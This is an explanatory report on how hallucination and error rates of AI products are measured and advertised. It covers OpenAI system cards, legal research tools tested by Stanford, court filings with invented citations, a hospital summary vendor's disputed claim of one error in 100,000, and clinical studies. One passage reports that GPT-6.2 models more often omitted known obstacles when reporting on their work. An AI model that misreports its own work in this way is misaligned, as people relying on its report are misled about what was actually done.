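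The bias doesn't seem to have mattered much here. For both Sol and Luna, the reductions were about the same on the primary set, which OpenAI did not choose for past failures, as on the flagged conversations. This makes the August card's evidence of real improvement fairly strong, and it is a good reason to publish results for several prompt sets.

The 60% reduction in factual errors on flagged conversations, reported in August, was for an updated Sol measured against GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster everyday model. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had compared the July version of Sol with GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations and found that Sol made only "slightly fewer" factual errors. Much of the difference between the two results may come from comparing the updated Sol with a weaker model.

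OpenAI's description of the August test omits details that outsiders would need to check it. It does not give the number of prompts, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It does not name the grading model or report how often it agrees with human fact-checkers, and a grader can easily make more mistakes than a good model does. It also omits the number of claims per answer, how serious the errors were, and whether the tested models could search the web, which made a large difference in December.

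OpenAI also doesn't report how often ChatGPT declines to answer. A chatbot that answered every legal question with "ask a lawyer" would make no factual errors on the high-stakes set. OpenAI has reported abstentions separately for SimpleQA and could do the same here.

OpenAI may already have most of what it needs to estimate an everyday error rate. For the July card, it took a random sample of past conversations from users who allow their data to be used, had Sol write a new last reply for each, and used software to label the new replies. It then forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI also applied the method to several kinds of misleading behaviour, including fabricated facts, but warned that its automatic judge for that category was less precise. Checking whether a reply is true is harder than checking whether it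 is abusive. Even so, ChatGPT's users would learn more from a rough estimate with a stated margin of error than from a precise rate on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

### From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it changed the model's advertised hallucination rate twice in about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. The earliest copy, from 2:23 pm, gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 pm the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to 4.2% and 12.2%. Astra's advertised rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's at first, then 79% lower, then 66% lower again.

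An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model and the test run, and that the company had corrected the numbers to represent its best estimate. Noise of that size is as large as a hallucination rate of 2% or 4%, though it would matter little for a score of 80%. The changes also don't look much like random noise, since both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values. It seems more likely that OpenAI had two sets of results, produced under different conditions, and switched between them.

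Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model and the test settings are often still shifting in the days before a launch. Chen would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score, and such an explanation would have been enough here. The launch post also had a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", so they reflect each model's performance at its best setting, which a customer may not use.

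Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card had "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of items. With 200 items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the change to 2% could be due to chance. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about half a point, and chance would be unlikely to explain the change.

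OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is narrower than the August card, covering only flagged conversations. It reports how often a response contained any error and how often the model repeated the error a user had flagged. The second measure is useful because it shows whether OpenAI has fixed known mistakes. But the card has no claim-level rate, no high-stakes set and no primary set to compare with the flagged conversations. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings, and cautioned that error rates in normal use should be much lower than in this test.

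OpenAI continued to use the narrower format through the autumn. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from early October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each list only one hallucination test, on cases that users had flagged.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. The launch post for GPT-5.5 Instant had opened with factual accuracy, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has no section on factual errors. It has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding, cybersecurity and alignment. Artificial Analysis' rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra can't replace a factual error rate from OpenAI, because it comes from hard questions answered from memory and excludes the questions the model answered correctly.

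OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a safety test for "blocker deception", which concerns how a model reports on work that ran into difficulties. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles. A factual error rate could miss this. Suppose a model checks nine of a company's ten contracts and finds no problems, but the tenth file won't open. If it reports only that it checked nine contracts and found no problems, every claim is true, but the reader may conclude that all the contracts are fine. As people give models longer tasks, such omissions may do more harm than wrong dates.

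### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic's system cards use different categories. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests separately for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations", presumably errors about what the user has supplied. It also tests whether the model accepts false premises and whether it abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. Someone looking for a failure like GPT-5.2's missing charts would probably find it sooner under these headings than in OpenAI's section on deception.

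The guide's main finding is that Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Like OpenAI's reductions, this result only compares Anthropic's model with the company's own older ones, so it does not show how often Mythos Preview is wrong or whether it is more accurate than ChatGPT.

Google has been more open than OpenAI about its method, at least for FACTS Grounding. It has published the size of the test, the judges' names and the judges' error rates, while OpenAI's description of its August test includes none of these. But OpenAI's test uses real conversations, which are better evidence of what ChatGPT's users experience than requests that come with a document, as in FACTS Grounding.

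Buyers can't use this evidence to rank the three companies' products by how often they mislead ordinary users. A ranking would require testing all the products on the same real conversations with the same grader. OpenAI has good reason not to publish its users' chats, even with the names removed. But it could let an outside auditor run rival models on those chats inside the company and publish the number of prompts, the grader's error rate, and the shares of right, wrong and declined answers.

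## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT makes factual errors, but in 2023 and 2024 some companies selling AI research tools to lawyers advertised that their tools avoided or eliminated hallucinations by using retrieval, which means fetching cases and statutes from a legal database before answering. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University tested three of these tools and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. The tools have improved since, so those rates are out of date, but the arguments over what counts as a hallucination and which answers belong in the total are still relevant.

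### How the promises changed

Lawyers had good reason to want a tool that didn't invent cases. In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a court filing that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Damien Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes this one.

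Vendors presented their products as the safe alternative. Casetext advertised that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and bought Casetext in 2023, wrote that "we avoid" hallucinations in its own new tool by relying on Westlaw's content. Its main rival, LexisNexis, promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

For *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, 2026), Charlotin compared archived copies of the vendors' websites with the current ones. LexisNexis had replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post and deleted the opening paragraph, which contained the promise. The original phrase remained in the post's web address and in the Australian version. Thomson Reuters had switched to talking about reducing hallucinations and told users to verify everything.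 The start-up UnlikelyAI, whose home page had led with "hallucination-free" in mid-2025, had dropped the phrase.

Charlotin had expected to find more vendors promising perfection. Harvey, one of the best-known start-ups, seems never to have promised it, and published its own hallucination rate. Even the Thomson Reuters article that said "we avoid" told lawyers to check their sources. But sales staff may have promised more than the websites did. One lawyer who had filed invented cases told the court that, in training sessions, a vendor called Eve had given reassurances about its safeguards. Another lawyer told the court what LexisNexis had promised, but was still fined $3,500.

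### What the Stanford researchers counted

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, as well as GPT-4 without a database. The study first appeared in May 2024, and a journal published it the following year.

Each system received 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or the date, such as whether a recent ruling had changed the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

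The researchers registered the questions before the test, when they had tried only one of them on any product. This matters because researchers can easily make a product look bad by choosing questions after seeing which ones it fails.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, deciding whether it was correct and whether its sources supported it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The possible answers would receive these grades:

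| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

An extra grader, who had not seen the original grades, marked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. That is good agreement for open-ended legal questions, but the graders still disagreed on about seven answers, so a difference of a few percentage points between two products would be weak evidence that one is better.

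Magesh and colleagues defined hallucination more broadly than the vendors did. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations led to real documents. They point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case that another judge had decided.

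Thomson Reuters also used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One executive seemed to use it only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any plausible answer that was completely false. Mike Dahn, the head of product management for Westlaw, later recommended "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), because people often take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. Those words are clearer, and they would have made the original advertisements much harder to write, because nobody could promise a research tool with no errors.

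The broad definition of hallucination suits lawyers better than the narrow one because it also covers errors about real cases. A lawyer can search for a case and learn within seconds that it doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to learn that it contradicts the tool's answer.

### Two rankings from the same answers

The ranking of the products depends on whether the total includes incomplete answers. The last column below leaves them out and is calculated from the published rates:

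| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of all questions | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | ≈21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | ≈44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | just over 17% | ≈45–50% |

Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate over all questions was about the same as Lexis+ AI's and half Westlaw's. When incomplete answers are excluded, its rate was no better than Westlaw's and more than twice Lexis+ AI's. It often couldn't give a useful answer because it had access only to Thomson Reuters' collection of practical guides and articles. It gave almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones, while Lexis+ AI gave nearly four accurate answers for every hallucinated one.

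All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 across all questions. When the two Thomson Reuters products gave a direct answer, however, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Length probably explains some of Westlaw's disadvantage, but not most of it. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a steady rate per word, lengthening its answers to 350 words would raise its rate in the last column from 21% to only about 31%. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, at 175 words, and its rate in that column was no better than Westlaw's.

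### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters objected was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, agreed that the comparison was unfair. It added that the study quoted Dahn's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that Dahn was talking about the Westlaw tool. A law firm's chief knowledge officer asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's example questions, and it correctly answered where Ask Practical Law AI had failed.

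Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The original comparison was unfair, but Thomson Reuters had caused this by withholding the tool. After the company granted access, the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the product originally tested, which the company had said was the wrong one to test.

Dahn's "nearly zero" is a little more defensible in context, because the next sentence was about made-up case names and statutes. Most of the Westlaw errors that the study describes in detail involve real cases that the tool described incorrectly, but they also include an invented paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. A customer who heard "nearly zero" would hardly expect a third of the answers to contain some kind of hallucination.

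LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination, and that it had released a better version in late April, after the test. All of this may be true, but LexisNexis (2024) also used the study in its marketing, quoting the finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated "more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI" when only responsive answers were counted. That figure relied on the same wide definition and on the denominator that made its competitor look worst.

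In the most substantial objection, Dahn, writing for Thomson Reuters, suggested that the Stanford researchers had asked types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Dahn reported that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreements.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were deliberately hard and that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers see hallucinations in daily work. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask. A hard test is still fair, because the aim was to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertisements claimed. Unusual questions do not explain the hallucinations either, since the products were most accurate on questions with false premises, which least resemble ordinary research, and still hallucinated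 often on general questions of law.

Dahn's post does not include the test questions or define "accuracy", so an outsider can't check the 90%. The figure is plausible for easier questions. But even this figure, the company's own best, would mean that about one answer in ten was inaccurate, which contradicts the idea that its tool avoided errors.

### How retrieval goes wrong

Retrieval reduces guessing about rare facts, such as the date of an obscure case. The tool turns the question into a search, picks the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can copy the date from the record. But the tool can fail at several points.

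A legal research tool can fetch the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Search software often looks for similar wording, which was misleading here. Sometimes a tool would need to do legal reasoning before searching. In a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, the issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

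Even when the search finds the right document, the model can misread it. Besides the court's own decision, a court opinion contains the facts, both sides' arguments and the rulings of lower courts, and a model can mistake any of these for the decision. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

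These tools can also present outdated law as current. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars, from a case known as *Arturo D.*, as if it still applied, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule. Checking that the citation exists would not have caught the error, nor would checking that *Lopez* is still good law.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers kept them from seeing the sources of the claims that most needed checking.

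Finally, a tool can accept a user's false premise. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) gives an example in which Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She had joined the majority, but the tool answered that her dissent concerned international copyright. The example came from a trial run that the published rates exclude, and such errors were rare in the main test.

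The researchers compared the fetched documents with the answers to work out what had contributed to each hallucination. Some had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that did not apply, including overruled law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
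| Accepting a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each product's hallucinations, not of all its answers. They suggest that LexisNexis had most to gain from a better search and Thomson Reuters from a better model. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, which Westlaw's tool apparently used, so errors of reasoning are probably much less common now. But a better model still needs a search that finds recent decisions, such as one last month that overruled an earlier case.

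A faithfulness test such as Vectara's would miss many of these failures, because it would pass a perfect summary of an overruled case.

### The products in 2026

People still quote the Stanford rates as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes legal research systems, in the present tense, as hallucinating "at rates of 17%-33%". In the LLRX article, Charlotin calls it "foolish and cringe" to use the study against vendors in 2026, because both specialist tools and ordinary chatbots are much better now. Charlotin considers it just as foolish to claim that the newest technique has ended hallucinations.

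That is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Running the Stanford questions on today's products would give a direct comparison. The researchers withheld a random half of their dataset for later tests so that developers could not train their models on it.

Court records show that legal products still play a part in some errors. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database as of 12 October. Only 117 named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product made for lawyers.

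According to Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase*, lawyers are naming specific legal tools more often when they explain hallucinations. They have a motive to do so, since trusting Westlaw is less embarrassing than trusting ChatGPT. In some cases, the lawyer used several tools and the court did not establish which one produced the error. These cases can show that using a professional product does not guarantee a filing without errors, but they don't measure how often the products fail.

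### Counting invented citations in court

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It does not cover every false citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British tracker, whose looser rule includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

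Most of these cases have little to do with the products Stanford tested. Vaquill found that in 885 of the 1,492 American entries, the person responsible was representing themselves. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people behind such filings had most often used chatbots.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". This judgement carries some weight because Charlotin has also developed a citation checker, which would give most people a reason to make the problem sound worse.

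The counts for the latest quarters may still rise, however. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 counted for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions that Charlotin had just found.

None of these counts is a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI. That number is probably large and growing. Ho's more recent research, mentioned by Stanford HAI, found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two Californian counties. The number of cases with detected hallucinations fell by 19% between the first quarter and the third. If the number of AI-written filings stayed the same over that period, the rate of detected hallucinations per AI-written filing also fell by 19%, but if it doubled, the rate fell by 59%.

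The counts also depend on which errors judges and opposing parties notice. An invented case is easy to expose because nobody can find it. If newer tools cite real cases but sometimes misstate what the court decided, fewer errors will be recorded in the database, even if court filings contain just as many.

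## A hospital software firm's claim of one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, alleging that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this and paid no fine. Neither side's public statements included the data needed to settle the question. To support the claim, reviewers would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

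### From one in 1,000 to one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies makes software that drafts a summary of each patient's condition and treatment for doctors, nurses and case managers. When it announced its millionth summary in August 2023, the company said its severe hallucination rate was less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000 (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It guaranteed that rate in its contracts, and its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was "on track" for less than one error in a million summaries. The announcement did not explain how the company measured the rate, and its opening lines left out the word "severe".

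The announcement also mentioned studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. This comparison is biased in the software's favor because a record can contain years of entries, so it has many more chances to be wrong than one summary does. And a summary that repeats a wrong allergy from the record counts as free of hallucination.

The company's later advertising claimed a hallucination rate 100 times lower than its 2023 announcement had. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company put its "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and its "severe" rate below one per 100,000, which is the same number. A reader could easily miss the change, because the company wrote one in 1,000 as ".001" in the announcement and one in 100,000 as ".001%" in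 the later advertising.

### The dispute with Texas

In a press release on 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. The press release did not include a corrected rate, so it is unclear whether investigators found too many severe errors or found that the company lacked evidence for its figure.

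Pieces replied that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. In a statement that appears in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company argued that the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity classification and did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that no industry-wide classification existed and that it had paid no penalty.

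The company was right about the penalty. Its point about safety is weaker because, according to Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health*, the agreement requires it to tell customers about risks to patients, including physical injury from an inaccurate output. But the settlement doesn't prove that the figures were false, because it was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which is not an admission of an earlier violation under *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*.

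### What Pieces has to disclose

The most useful term applies whenever Pieces advertises a metric about the output of its generative AI. It must clearly explain what the metric means and how it, or anyone else, calculated it. For the severe hallucination rate, a proper explanation would cover at least three things that the number leaves out:

- What the 100,000 are. The 2023 target was in summaries, but if the later figure counted sentences and a summary had 30 of them, one severe error per 100,000 sentences would be about one per 3,300 summaries.
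- When the company counted the errors. Pieces credited its low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision". If people corrected the drafts first, the rate describes the software and its human reviewers together.
- Which errors were severe, and who decided.

The agreement also bans false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about the products, including claims about how Pieces tests them. Pieces must give customers documents that explain each product's intended use, its known limitations, the types of data and models behind it, and what staff need to know to use it properly.

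These duties run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024). Pieces says that Texas can end the duties after one year on request. If the company breaks the agreement, a court will treat the breach as evidence of a violation unless the company can rebut it. The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

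Pieces stayed in business after the settlement. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, chose its platform in 2025, and another Dallas company bought Pieces that September, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*.

### How many checks the claim needs

Suppose reviewers check *N* summaries and find no severe errors. The true rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If each summary independently has a probability *p* of containing a severe error, the chance that all *N* are clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

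(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small *p* this gives

p ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Summaries checked, with no severe errors | 95% upper limit on the severe error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

A company that checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could therefore claim a rate below 0.3%. That would be a good result, but the advertised rate was 300 times lower. If the company found one severe error, it would need a sample of about 474,000 summaries to support the advertised rate, and if it found two, it would need about 630,000.

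A product that only just meets the claim will usually fail this test, since 300,000 summaries would contain three severe errors on average. Even a product with a true rate of one in a million would have a 26% chance of at least one severe error in the sample. To show that its error rate is below some figure, a vendor needs either a true rate far below that figure or a very large sample.

Pieces had enough summaries, having produced more than 5.4 million by September 2024. At a rate of one severe error in 100,000, these would include about 54 severe errors, and at one in 1,000, about 5,400. The obstacle is the time needed to check them. In a study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that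 speed, one person working full-time would need 230 years, or 460,000 hours, to check 300,000 summaries. Even if Pieces' summaries took only five minutes each, the job would take more than 12 years.

A program could do the first round. If it flagged 1% of the 300,000 summaries, clinicians would have 3,000 to read. At 92 minutes each, that is a little over two years' work for one person. A hospital software company could afford that, but the result would depend on how well the program catches severe errors.

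### When errors cluster or reviewers miss them

The rule of three assumes that each summary is an independent test. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If the software misreads a patient's history on Monday, it may well make the same mistake on Tuesday. In the extreme case, where a patient's 14 summaries are either all right or all wrong, 300,000 error-free summaries amount to only about 21,400 independent checks. The upper limit is then 14 errors per 100,000 summaries instead of one. The correct limit would be somewhere between the two, but a sample without errors can't show where, because it has no errors to check for clustering. A safer design would check one summary per patient.

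Errors can also cluster by hospital, software version or type of request. An update that makes the software misread one hospital's medication lists could cause thousands of errors in a week, even if the previous month's results were clean. Users of the hospital system in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) asked for everything from a yes-or-no answer on whether a patient had lost consciousness to a full discharge summary with medications and follow-up appointments. A low error rate on one of these tasks is weak evidence of a low error rate on the other.

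Missed errors weaken the claim directly. If reviewers catch a share *s* of the severe errors, the upper limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × N)

With a catch rate of 50%, the vendor needs 600,000 clean summaries. With a catch rate of 10%, it needs three million.

In the UMass Amherst and Mendel study, experts missed hallucinations that an automatic detector found, though the detector also tended to overestimate the number. A vendor could estimate what share of severe errors its reviewers catch by planting some in summaries and counting how many they find, although real errors may be harder to spot.

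Corrections during ordinary hospital work are a much poorer check. In the 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of one Houston hospital was reassured by the low percentage of edits clinicians had made to the summaries. But a doctor who trusts a summary has little reason to compare it with the record, and the product is supposed to save that time. The low percentage could mean that the summaries had few errors or that few clinicians checked them.

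### Who decides what is severe

It makes sense to count severe errors separately. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary that mistakenly says a patient's wife is vomiting, which probably won't affect the patient's care. A system with more errors overall can be the better choice if fewer of them are dangerous.

Companies define severe errors differently. Abridge, which sells software that writes clinical notes, calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that, uncorrected, it would most likely harm care or has a non-trivial chance of leading to substantial harm. Its "moderate" category still includes some claims with a low but real risk to patient safety. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) calls an error major if it could change the patient's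 diagnosis or treatment.

Suppose a summary includes a made-up mild penicillin allergy. The doctor might prescribe a different antibiotic because of it, so the error is major under Asgari and colleagues' rule. Under Abridge's rule it might be only moderate, because the alternative would usually work just as well. Borderline cases like this can greatly change a very low error rate. If reviewers find two severe errors in 200,000 summaries, the measured rate is one in 100,000, and reclassifying one of them as moderate halves it.

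Pieces was right that no standard classification existed in 2024. Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis were still developing one in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (2026), by adapting a method engineers use to identify how a system might fail and how serious each failure would be. Without a standard, it is more important for a vendor to publish its own rules. It would also help if clinicians from outside the company applied them without knowing which product they were judging.

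A severe hallucination rate also does not include omissions. Leaving a patient's blood thinner out of a summary used before surgery could kill the patient, but it would not count as a hallucination. A vendor can lower its hallucination rate by making summaries shorter and more cautious, which tends to increase omissions.

### What clinical studies have found

Asgari and colleagues published the kind of detail missing from Pieces' announcement. They had a language model write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors, in 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence of every note against the transcript and looked for relevant parts that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

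| | Sentences checked | All errors | Major errors | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (0.65%) | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (0.58%) | 0.64 |

Counting only major hallucinations cuts the headline rate by more than half. Major omissions have a slightly lower rate than major hallucinations, even though there were more than three times as many of them. This is because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts and hallucinations by the number in the notes, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences.

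The 1.47% is an average over good and bad versions of the software. In one experiment, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose to 25, compared with four in an experiment without that step, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. A different prompt with more detailed instructions on style led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, improving on a prompt that had told the model every decision was "life or death".

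One major hallucination in 25 notes is encouraging, but the 95% upper limit is about 18% of notes. The 12,999 sentences from the pooled experiments add less evidence than a sample of that size normally would, because they come from repeated runs on a small set of consultations. The paper reports fewer major errors than earlier studies found in notes written by people, but the human figure it cites, at least one error and four omissions per note, is not limited to major errors.

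This study also came from a vendor, TORTUS, which sells software for writing clinical notes. It developed the framework and used GPT-4 to demonstrate it. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and writing notes on short consultations is a different task from summarizing hospital records, so the results can't show that Pieces' claim was false. Still, an average of about one major hallucination for every five notes is nearly 19,000 times the rate Pieces advertised, if the two are counted the same way. Better software and a narrower definition of "severe" could explain part of the gap, but hospitals had good reason to ask for the calculation behind Pieces' figure.

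*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also describes a review of 30 studies in which only two tested a system on data from outside the institutions or populations used to develop it, and only one analysed the risks to patients. In one study it cites, AI summaries were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Such comparisons are useful for judging typical quality, but a system can outperform experts in most cases and still make a dangerous error once in 1,000 summaries.

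A 2024 study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, compared AI-written notes with physicians' own. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI notes averaged 4.52 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, while the physicians' notes averaged 4.90 and 4.50. The physicians' notes also fell short of 5, and a hospital deciding whether to buy such software needs that comparison more than an error rate of zero.

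Newer research is better at reporting omissions, but its samples are still far too small to support claims about very rare errors. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians checked 104 summaries for accuracy and completeness. Even if all 104 had been perfect, the upper limit on the error rate would have been about 3%. A July 2026 study of stroke treatment advice, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, reports that a system of several cooperating agents had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, against 33.6% for a single model. Its omission rate was also lower, at 24.5% against 38.5%, so it did not reduce hallucinations by leaving more out. Treatment advice is harder than summarising, so these rates are weak evidence of how often summaries contain errors.

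### Action against accuracy claims since 2024

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a clearer case in April 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Chris Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's complaint as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025).

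The main problem was the choice of test material. Workado claimed to have developed the tool on varied writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text. A detector might do well on student essays and still fail on the blog posts its customers wanted to check.

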